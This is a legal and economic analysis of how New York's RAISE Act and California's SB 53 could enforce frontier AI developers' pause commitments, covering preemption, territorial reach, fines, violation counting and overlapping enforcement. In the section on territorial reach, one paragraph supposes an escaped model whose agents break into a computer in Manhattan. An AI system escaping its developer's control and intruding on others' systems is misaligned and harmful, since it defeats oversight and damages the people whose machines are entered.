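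Developers also object to following different rules in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws are now similar enough to form "a de facto national compliance standard", and a company can satisfy several minimum standards by meeting the strictest. Accreditation could cause more trouble, because from 2029 New York would accept only verifiers that DIGIT had accredited, while California might require its own licensed auditors. One company could then have to pay for several audits of the same framework. The states could avoid this by recognizing one another's auditors. S10373 does not require that, but it would allow DIGIT to arrange it through its accreditation rules.

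The doubt about officials' expertise applies mainly to S10456. An auditor checks a company's conduct against the company's own text, but DIGIT would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards reduce it enough. The office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. If it chose badly, it could force every developer to run useless tests or to pause over a harmless capability.

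Supporters can answer that the office would have until mid-2028, would not have to write standards from scratch, and could correct mistakes at each annual review. Leaving the decision to developers also has a drawback, because they have a financial interest in the answer as well as the expertise. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on California's recommendations, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria currently gets more oversight than its models.

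The consultation that S10456 requires would bring in outside expertise, but much of it would come from the companies that DIGIT is supposed to regulate. An inexperienced office might well adopt standards that every large developer's framework already meets, and companies could then delete any pause commitment that went beyond those standards.

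## Federal preemption and the territorial reach of state law

Congress could preempt the framework duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act by statute, but President Trump cannot do so by executive order. Congress had not passed such a statute by early December 2026. The leading bill would replace the state duties with federal ones, some of which would be stricter for a developer that breaks a pause commitment.

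New York's law also has a territorial limit, covering a model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The law is therefore better at enforcing promises about releasing a model than promises about training one.

### What the December 2025 order does

Federal law overrides state law when it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or a rule that a statute authorizes. An executive order is ordinarily an instruction to federal officials, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, leaves state AI laws in effect until a court blocks them or Congress displaces them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. Fox-Sowell overstates the order's effect by describing it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

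The order instead puts pressure on states. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify the onerous laws. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would directly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the commission's powers come from communications statutes, and it would struggle to show that those powers extend to a developer's safety framework.

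The attorney general created the task force in a memo on January 9, 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Its members come from the Justice Department's leadership offices, its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, and they consult the White House adviser David Sacks on which laws to challenge (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). The law firm Baker Botts contrasts this approach with airline deregulation, where Congress itself overrode the states (*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). The task force instead has to challenge each law separately and persuade a judge.

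The task force also needs a legal ground. No federal statute governs frontier developers' safety frameworks, so state laws on the subject have no such statute to conflict with. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set up only voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The task force would therefore have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

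### The federal record so far

Colorado is the only state whose AI law Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over that law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. This appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The Justice Department argued that Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. That argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act because neither regulates discrimination.

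Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one on May 14, before any court had ruled. Efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued, so the lawsuit may not have caused the change, but a state can evidently weaken its law without losing in court.

Broadband Breakfast's review of a year of federal action, published on November 29, lists no lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). CSIS interprets the request as covering both existing and future state laws.

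In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the commission would still have to identify a federal rule that prevents a developer from publishing and following a safety framework.

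### What Congress might pass

Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed combining preemption with federal safety duties. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. The proposal has since gone through three versions.

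| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Bar laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Bar "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date in the preemption section | Sent to committee on July 23 |
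| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Displace state laws that protect the public less than the federal one, and keep those that protect it more | Summary published, full text to follow |

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) quotes the June wording. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), concluded that it could preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The July bill is narrower, but its sponsors had the same laws in mind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the preemption clause is aimed at.

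The clause is less clear than that summary. Under section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" in the three areas, but the section doesn't define "new". If it means obligations that states add after the bill becomes law, the clause would preempt Gounardes's audit bill but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If it means obligations on top of the federal ones, the clause would preempt all three. The sponsors' summary and the word "enforce" favor the second reading.

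A state could still argue that the clause spares the duty most important to a pause commitment, the duty to follow a safety framework. The clause covers outside audits, incident reports, and the "disclosure" of a developer's safety policies, and following a framework is none of these. An attorney general could concede that the state can no longer make OpenAI publish a framework but argue that it can still penalize OpenAI for breaking one. A court might find this distinction too clever, because both duties concern the same document and the federal bill has its own duty to comply.

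That federal duty would be stronger than either state's in several ways:

- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, at up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 leaves the counting to the courts.
- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might stop a developer from deleting a pause commitment if the department chose to require one.
- Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would need a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.
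- The secretary of commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking that order would cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also cover some companies that the state laws do not. Its lower tier for large developers starts at $50 million in revenue, if the company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded startup with few customers could have to keep its promises too, which would weaken the argument that a careful company falls behind its competitors by pausing.

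State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, so New York's would not necessarily lose her role, but she would have less power than under her own state's statute. For the outside-assessment duties, at least, once the federal government sues a developer under the bill, no state may bring a new case over the same violations, and any state case already under way has to wait. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer could file a mild case and settle it.

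Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would give developers "clear rules of the road" and prevent a patchwork of state laws. That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law generally, because the three states have copied so much from one another. CSIS suggests that letting state frameworks develop could speed up a national law by showing Congress what works. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the July bill's preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive that preemption, since they do not concern developer disclosure, audits or incident reports.

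Trahan's November revision moves toward the critics' position by letting more protective state laws stand, an approach her summary calls "floor preemption". Unless it is enacted first, the bill will lapse with all other pending bills when the new Congress takes office in January. The new House will be Democratic, but any bill the new Congress passes would still need Trump's signature or a veto override.

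### Whether two laws are safer than one

New York's law would be almost no use as a backup if Congress preempted California's. The two laws impose the same duties in nearly the same words, so a preemption clause broad enough to displace one will usually displace the other.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Congress displaces both laws and, if it doesn't, an independent 10 percent chance for each law that a court strikes it down. California's law would have a 72 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the two survived would be 79 percent. If each law faced the same 28 percent total risk for unrelated reasons, that second figure would be 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much less reliable a second law is as a backup when both face the same threat.

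A federal floor would separate the two state laws more. If judges compared each state law as a whole with the federal act, an act with audits and minimum standards might displace both. If they compared individual provisions, New York would have an advantage because DIGIT can make rules. For instance, DIGIT could require a developer to report within days that it had broken a training pause, and the state could defend that rule as more protective than the federal one. California would need a new statute to add such a requirement.

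A second state law helps most when the first is challenged in court. California is in the Ninth Circuit and New York is in the Second, and a ruling by one federal appeals court does not bind the other. A developer might argue, for example, that requiring a safety framework violates the First Amendment by forcing it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other contested content. California would answer that a safety framework is closer to a product disclosure because it describes a company's own practices. If the Ninth Circuit sided with the developer, New York could still enforce its act until the Second Circuit or the Supreme Court reached the same conclusion.

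### Training in one state, selling in another

New York's act, as quoted by Cooley, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no such clause, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't apply outside the state. That presumption is little help to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose headquarters are in San Francisco. If their managers decide there to continue a forbidden training run, California can argue that the breach happened in California, even if the computers are in Texas.

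New York has no comparable claim to the companies, so the act's reach depends largely on the model's connection to the state. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and sells it to New York users without the outside test of its safeguards that the developer's framework requires before release. The act plainly applies, because the developer has deployed the model in New York.

It is harder to apply the act to a broken promise about training. Suppose the company trains a model past the point where it promised to stop in March, then releases the model in September. The model had no connection with New York in March, so the company would argue that the act didn't yet cover it. The attorney general could reply that the clause requires deployment in New York but doesn't specify when, so the September release brings the model's whole history within the act. The clause doesn't settle this. Even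 if the state is right, it can sue only after the release, when it is too late to enforce the pause.

A developer that uses a model only internally, outside New York, appears to fall outside the act. It would not have to send DIGIT a summary of that model's risks, however capable the model was. But the words "in part" may cover more than a company expects. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in New York City. If one engineer there helps to train the model, the company is developing it partly in New York, and if staff there use it, it is operating there. A company could avoid being covered by keeping its New York employees away from the model, but it would have to do so throughout training.

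An escaped model could also trigger the act. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City. If agents running in Texas broke into a computer in Manhattan, the attorney general could argue that the underlying model was operating partly in New York, even though its developer never meant it to.

### Leaving New York

A company could try to escape the act by withdrawing its frontier models from New York. It would have to block New York users and either close its New York offices or stop them from working on those models. Withdrawing would not cancel penalties for earlier violations. It could also be difficult, because a customer in New Jersey might build the model into a product that people use in Manhattan, and the attorney general could treat that as deployment in New York.

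Kraken and several other cryptocurrency exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers in 2015 when DFS began to require a license, but frontier developers have much less reason to leave. About 6 percent of Americans live in New York, so a developer with $20 billion in American revenue might lose $1.2 billion a year by leaving, which is 400 times the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a repeat violation. Paying the fine would cost far less, and amending its framework before breaking it would cost the developer even less than that.

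Withholding a single model from New York is a more plausible tactic. The act applies model by model, so a developer could keep selling its older models in New York while releasing the new one everywhere else, in breach of its promise. New York would have no clear case over that release. The company would lose some sales but keep its lead over rivals in the rest of the country. New Yorkers would still be at risk, because the model could help someone in another state build a weapon. SB 53 would still apply to a company based in California.

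### What the Constitution allows after *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is the natural basis for a federal challenge to a law about "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

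The Supreme Court made that challenge harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians ate came from other states, so the law in practice regulated how farmers in Iowa and elsewhere housed their pigs. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

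The producers also relied on an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The Court rejected this argument too, by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Some justices thought judges cannot weigh money against the welfare of animals, and others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices would keep the test for later cases.

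The RAISE Act should fairly easily pass the Pike balancing test, which weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Its main burden is writing, publishing and following a document that large developers already have to produce for California, and New York can point to the safety of its residents as the benefit. A strict minimum standard from DIGIT would be a heavier burden, particularly if it conflicted with another state's.

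*Ross* left some limits on state power in place. The Court distinguished California's pork law from one that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld an order blocking Minnesota's limit on generic drug price increases because the law applied to manufacturers' sales to distributors outside Minnesota. The court ruled this way even though the drugs later reached Minnesota patients.

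A New York case over a training run in Texas could resemble either decision. If the attorney general sought a penalty for the training itself, the company would cite the Minnesota ruling, which does not bind New York's federal courts but might persuade them. Her case would be stronger if she argued that the violation was deploying in New York a model developed in breach of the company's framework. That would be closer to California's pork rule, which applied to sales in the state even though it depended on conduct elsewhere. The RAISE Act's wording doesn't fit this argument perfectly, because it penalizes failure to comply with the framework and doesn't ban the sale of the resulting model.

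The academic exemption is more vulnerable to challenge. It covers accredited colleges in New York that do academic research, but not MIT or Stanford, and courts are much more suspicious of laws that favor in-state institutions than of laws that only have effects in other states. In *Triumph Foods v. Campbell*, a 2024 case over Massachusetts's pork law, a federal judge found that one exemption favored in-state slaughterhouses, but struck out only that exemption and left the rest of the law in place. If a court did the same in New York, a successful challenger might gain very little, because the framework duty would stay the same for every commercial developer.

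## What a second state adds to the cost of breaking a pause

From January 1, 2027, a large developer that breaks a pause commitment in its safety framework can face penalties in New York as well as California. New York's fines are higher for a developer that commits more than one violation, but even the two states' fines combined are small for a company of Anthropic's size. New York's attorney general adds more than the fines do, because that office can demand documents and ask a judge to stop a release. Neither the fines nor these powers help much if the developer removes the commitment from its framework before acting against it.

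### Five ways to give up a pause

A developer can amend its framework, break it openly, break it secretly, read it narrowly, or drop a promise it made outside the framework. The table applies if both laws survive any federal challenge and New York's law covers the model.

| What the developer does | California's likely response | What New York adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amends its framework before acting | None, if the developer publishes the change and a truthful reason within 30 days | Almost nothing, unless DIGIT requires faster notice |
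| Breaks its framework openly | A suit for up to $1 million per violation, perhaps with a request for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law | A second suit, with up to $3 million for each later violation, and perhaps an injunction under section 63(12) |
| Breaks its framework secretly | None until an insider or a document reveals the breach, then penalties for the breach and any false statements about it | Another channel for whistleblowers, risk summaries on a schedule the state must approve, and any reporting rule DIGIT adopts |
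| Reads an unclear promise narrowly | Probably no suit, judging by the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex | A second attorney general reading the same text, and perhaps a DIGIT rule requiring clearer wording |
| Drops a promise made in a voluntary policy or an essay | None, unless the company misled people | More deception laws, including the Martin Act for statements to investors |

New York adds the most to a developer's fines when the breach is open, but few developers will choose an open breach because they can avoid a fine by amending their framework first. Most open breaches will be mistakes, or decisions that managers made before the company's lawyers knew about them.

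A secret breach is more tempting, because the company gets credit for pausing while it keeps training. It can also produce several violations at once. A company might train past its stopping point, omit this from the risk summary it sends the state, and tell the public it is following its framework. California could seek up to $3 million for those three violations and New York up to $7 million. New York's territorial limit could block its claims, though, if the company trained the model entirely in other states.

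The last row of the table may describe the most common case. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, but the pause commitment it dropped two months later was in a different document. Having a second state enforce the same kind of framework does not affect promises that companies leave out of it.

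### Fines against the gain from breaking a pause

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a potential offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine is an expected penalty of $5 million. If companies were indifferent to risk, that would deter one that stood to gain $3 million but not one that stood to gain $20 million.

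In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had held off pretraining its next base model for more than a month while it improved protections against theft. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company warned similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

The gain from breaking a pause can be very large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a new model would raise revenue at a company that size by 5 percent, releasing it six weeks early by breaking a pause would bring in about $390 million in extra revenue, before costs and before counting any lasting lead over rivals. The 5 percent is invented, but it is modest for an industry in which a new model can attract customers within days.

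For *n* violations, California can impose fines of up to *n* million dollars. New York can impose up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, for a total of 3*n* − 2 million dollars. Together, the two states can impose up to 4*n* − 2 million dollars.

| Violations | California | New York | Both | Both, as a share of $17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | 0.01% |
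| 3 | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million | 0.06% |
| 10 | $10 million | $28 million | $38 million | 0.2% |
| 43 | $43 million | $127 million | $170 million | 1% |
| 170 | $170 million | $508 million | $678 million | 4% |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $2 million about every sixteen minutes and $38 million in about five hours. A company that size would have to commit 170 violations to owe 1 percent of its quarterly revenue in penalties under California's law alone, or 43 under both laws. From 2028, Illinois could add penalties as large as New York's.

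New York's share also depends on how a court reads "subsequent violation". If the term covers only a violation that follows an earlier judgment, New York's maximum in a first case falls to $1 million per violation. Ten violations would then cost up to $20 million in the two states together, and 85 would be needed to reach 1 percent of the quarter's revenue.

Even if both states were certain to sue, win and obtain the maximum, the developer would have to commit 98 violations before their combined fines matched a $390 million gain. Becker pointed out that a government can save money on detection and trials by raising fines, since a large fine makes up for a small chance of conviction. The caps in both laws prevent the attorneys general from raising fines in this way.

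*Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) describes an earlier version of California's bill with penalties from $10,000 to $10 million, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the cut from $10 million among the later amendments. Under the earlier cap, one violation in California could have cost five times the combined maximum that both states can now impose for it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that developers would have to answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". That was accurate, but the current penalties are a weak threat to the companies most likely to face an expensive pause.

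Smaller companies have more to fear, because $38 million is more than 7 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in just over $500 million. Such a company is less likely to have the most dangerous model, but it may have one close behind, and its decision to pause affects whether the leading developers feel able to do the same.

### What counts as one violation

All of these totals depend on *n*, but neither SB 53's penalty section, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines what counts as one violation. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a developer that left a forbidden model on sale for sixty days could owe up to $178 million in New York on top of California's $60 million.

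California courts have counted violations of consumer law in several ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), over misleading door-to-door sales of encyclopedias, the state Supreme Court counted the people who heard the sales pitch instead of the false claims in it. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld $6.8 million in penalties for misleading price comparisons, which the trial judge had calculated by the day. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), another appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

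These cases help an attorney general show that one course of conduct can contain many violations, but they fit a broken pause less well, because a company that secretly continues a training run has no audience members to count. If it also lied about the run to a million subscribers, counting each subscriber as a violation would allow a penalty of $1 trillion in California alone, and no court would accept that. Counting people makes sense when the maximum is $2,500 per violation, but when it is $1 million, a judge is more likely to count decisions, documents or perhaps days.

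The developer's best argument against counting each day as a separate violation comes from other California laws. The state's AI Transparency Act, which covers identifying AI-made content, sets a $5,000 penalty and makes each day of noncompliance "a discrete violation" (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). A law on checking users' ages sets penalties "per affected child" (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.503*). Because the legislature specified a unit in those laws but not in SB 53, a developer could argue that a single broken promise is a single violation.

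The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Alexandru Bittner had failed to file five annual reports of foreign bank accounts on time. The government counted 272 violations, one for each account, and sought $2.72 million. The Court counted five, one for each report, which reduced the penalty to $50,000. It observed that Congress had referred to individual accounts elsewhere in the same law, but not in the provision that applied to Bittner. The vote was five to four, and because the decision concerns a federal statute, it doesn't bind a state court interpreting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

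An attorney general could reasonably argue that each day is a separate violation. Both laws require developers to "comply with" their frameworks, a continuing duty that a company breaches again each day it ignores its framework. Both also tie the amount of each penalty to severity, so a judge could count sixty days without reaching an absurd total, for example by charging $100,000 for each day, or $6 million in all. If the whole period counted as one violation, a judge could distinguish a developer that withdrew the model after an hour from one that kept it on sale for a year only by setting a penalty between zero and $1 million.

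The dispute matters more in New York than in California because New York has a higher cap on later violations. If a company broke a six-week pause on its first day and kept going, counting each day as a violation would allow penalties of up to $42 million in California and $124 million in New York. New York could also make violations easier to count if DIGIT required a weekly report from any developer training a model past a threshold in its framework. Each missing report would be a failure to transmit a required document, so a developer that hid six weeks of training would have six such failures, whether or not a court accepted daily counting. California would need new legislation to do the same.

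### Whether two attorneys general are twice as likely to act

Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping authorities in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). If a car has two brake circuits, and each fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both will fail only one time in a hundred. The gain is smaller but still useful with two attorneys general who each have a 30 percent chance of suing. If they decide independently, the chance that neither sues is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the chance of a suit rises from 30 to 51 percent, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex example.

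Landau's result depends on the circuits failing for different reasons, but the two attorneys general would often have the same evidence, and either might leave the case to the other. The table shows how the 30 percent figure changes under different assumptions. Its last column gives the expected fine for ten violations, assuming any state that sues wins the maximum.

| How the states behave | Chance that at least one sues | Expected fine |
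|---|---|---|
| California enforces alone | 30% | $3 million |
| Both decide independently | 51% | $11.4 million |
| Both depend on the same evidence, which is too weak half the time | 42% | $11.4 million |
| New York sues only if California has not | 51% | $8.9 million |
| Each relies on the other, and its own chance of suing falls to 15% | 28% | $5.7 million |

In the third row, each state has a 60 percent chance of suing when the evidence is good enough and no chance when it isn't. Shared evidence makes it more likely that neither state sues, but it doesn't lower the expected fine, because the states also sue together more often. In the last row, two enforcers are slightly less likely than one to bring any case, but the expected fine still rises because New York's cap is higher. All the fines in the table are far below a $390 million gain.

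Scholars disagree about which of these patterns is typical. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that can each do a job but would rather leave the work to another agency. Ting finds that overlap helps most when lawmakers can't count on any agency to share their goals. If one agency already shares them, adding others can reduce the total effort. Zachary Clopton's *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (2016) is more favorable to overlap. Clopton studies cases in which the government and private plaintiffs can both sue, and argues that a second enforcer can correct the first one's mistakes and make up for its lack of money, information or motivation.

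Amanda Rose makes the opposing case in *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence* (2010), arguing that when several enforcers can punish the same conduct, nobody controls the total punishment, and companies may respond with wasteful precautions. The fines for breaking a pause are too low for this to be much of a worry when a leading developer commits a serious breach, but the objection is stronger against suits over small lapses.

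New York's attorney general has been a valuable second enforcer before. In the early 2000s the federal Securities and Exchange Commission was the main regulator of Wall Street's stock analysts, but Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, obtained emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged stocks they recommended to the public. Merrill agreed to pay $100 million in 2002, and the next year ten firms settled with federal and state authorities for about $1.4 billion. Spitzer's case supports Clopton's view, because the second office found evidence that the first had not pursued.

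California's position today differs from the commission's then because the state has already sued OpenAI, so nobody can assume that its attorney general avoids confrontation with the state's largest AI companies. On Ting's account, that makes New York's help less valuable for now. It becomes more valuable if a later California attorney general has other priorities, or if a lawsuit against one developer leaves too few staff to investigate another.

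SB 53 lets only California's attorney general seek penalties. The state could have authorized more enforcers, as it did in the AI Transparency Act, which lets city attorneys and county counsel sue, according to Public.Law. Some of the lawyers for its 58 counties would have had the staff and ambition to bring a case. New York partly makes up for their absence by adding an outside enforcer, though it can't enforce SB 53.

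Even when both states sue, the company may not pay both maximums. State attorneys general often investigate and settle together, and a judge deciding on the second penalty could consider that the company had already paid the first. The formula 4*n* − 2 therefore gives the most a developer could have to pay, and the likely total is lower.

### Document demands and court orders

An investigation can hurt a developer even if it never leads to a fine. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena, for information about consumer protection, privacy, and the safety and security of its products. Almazora reports that the company thought the demand worth disclosing to investors. In a case about a broken pause, executives would have to find the training logs, test results and messages about whether to continue. Lawyers would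 have to read them, and employees might have to testify.

A second state would not double this cost, since the company could hand over many of the same files, but it would make it harder for the company to limit what the authorities see. If California accepted a narrow set of documents, New York could insist on a broader one and share what it found. The two offices could also compare the company's answers. If an executive told California that a model had not crossed the threshold, but told New York that it had crossed with safeguards in place, the contradiction would be better evidence than either state started with.

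A court order is a more serious threat than a fine, because it can take away the gain from breaking the pause. If a judge kept the model off the market for the six weeks that the company in the earlier example had tried to save, the company would lose the $390 million, about ten times the maximum fine for ten violations. Both states may be able to get such an order under older laws, so New York adds a second chance of getting one rather than a new power. A New York judge might also limit the order to sales in New York, where about 6 percent of Americans live. That would cost the company about $23 million of the $390 million.

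The February amendment that extended New York's consumer law to unfair practices also makes an early order a little easier to seek. According to the sponsor's memo, quoted in JD Supra's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*, the attorney general can enforce the law through a special proceeding, which is faster than an ordinary lawsuit. A second law in March lets only the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices and limits private plaintiffs to deception claims (Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, 2026).

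The March law also has a provision that could help a developer escape. The attorney general must ordinarily warn a company before suing and let it explain why she should not. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment extends the time for a reply from five business days to ten calendar days, which is long enough for a board to delete a pause commitment and publish its reasons. The attorney general can skip the warning when she seeks a preliminary order and finds that notice would be against the public interest, and she would have a strong reason to do so in a case like this. She could also avoid the warning by relying on the RAISE Act or section 63(12), because the requirement applies to suits under the consumer law.

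Anthropic has supported a power to stop releases at the federal level. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the company was promoting a bill to let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A pause commitment usually applies well before a danger is imminent, so a developer could break one with a model that falls far short of that standard.

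### Investors and reputation

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, two months before the RAISE Act takes effect. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover business risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

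The specific threats that journalists picked out of the document don't include state fines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists only federal disputes and inquiries, involving the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The passages on regulation that Lansing quotes are about the burden of AI rules in general, including rules Anthropic supports, and don't estimate what a state penalty might cost. This is as expected, since investors care more about whether a government can restrict a product than about a fine equal to a few hours of revenue.

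Securities rules reinforce the difference. A listed company must tell investors about material lawsuits, including those it knows a government is planning. But it can generally leave out a suit that is mainly a claim for damages worth less than 10 percent of its current assets. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so its threshold would be around $13 billion. A company might argue that a $38 million penalty claim from two states falls under this exception. That argument would be much weaker if either state also asked for an order to withdraw the company's main product.

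Statements to investors create a separate risk for a developer that secretly breaks a pause. A general warning that safety plans may change protects a company less once the plans have changed. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue because the company had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it already knew that misuse had occurred. A developer could face the same claim if it warned that it might have to cut a pause short when it had already done so. New York's Martin Act would let the attorney general bring such a claim without proving intent, although that power does not depend on the RAISE Act.

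Shareholders may have little influence over whether Anthropic keeps or breaks a pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in control through a special class of share. He also concludes from it that the company will not slow down alone, and that the company believes it will lose to rivals unless its models speed up its own research. But Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus the pretraining delay of more than a month, so it has slowed down alone at least once. Founders with voting control can keep or break an expensive promise over shareholders' objections, and they will not lose their positions if the share price falls.

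Damage to a company's reputation could still exceed any fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, estimated that companies accused by federal authorities of misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which left little sign of any further loss from damaged reputations.

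This is likely because investors and customers punish a company more for cheating them than for endangering strangers. Breaking a pause resembles polluting, since the customer gets a more capable model sooner while everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe. If that comparison holds, an attorney general who proves only that a developer broke its framework may do it little damage beyond the fine. Proof that the company lied to customers or shareholders about the breach would do much more damage, and a second office with its own subpoenas makes that proof easier to find.

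Some business customers may react before a court decides anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon risks "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A state lawsuit over a safety promise is milder than a federal designation as a security risk, but a bank or hospital choosing between similar models might still avoid one whose developer two states were suing.

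Enforcement also affects what developers promise. In a passage quoted by Lansing, Anthropic told investors that regulators already "use our disclosures as the basis for heightened scrutiny", putting it at a disadvantage to less transparent competitors. The RAISE Act could add to that disadvantage. A developer that missed each of ten testing deadlines in its framework by a few days could in theory owe the same $38 million as one that committed ten serious breaches, while a competitor whose framework set no deadlines would owe nothing. A judge should, however, impose far less for such short delays.
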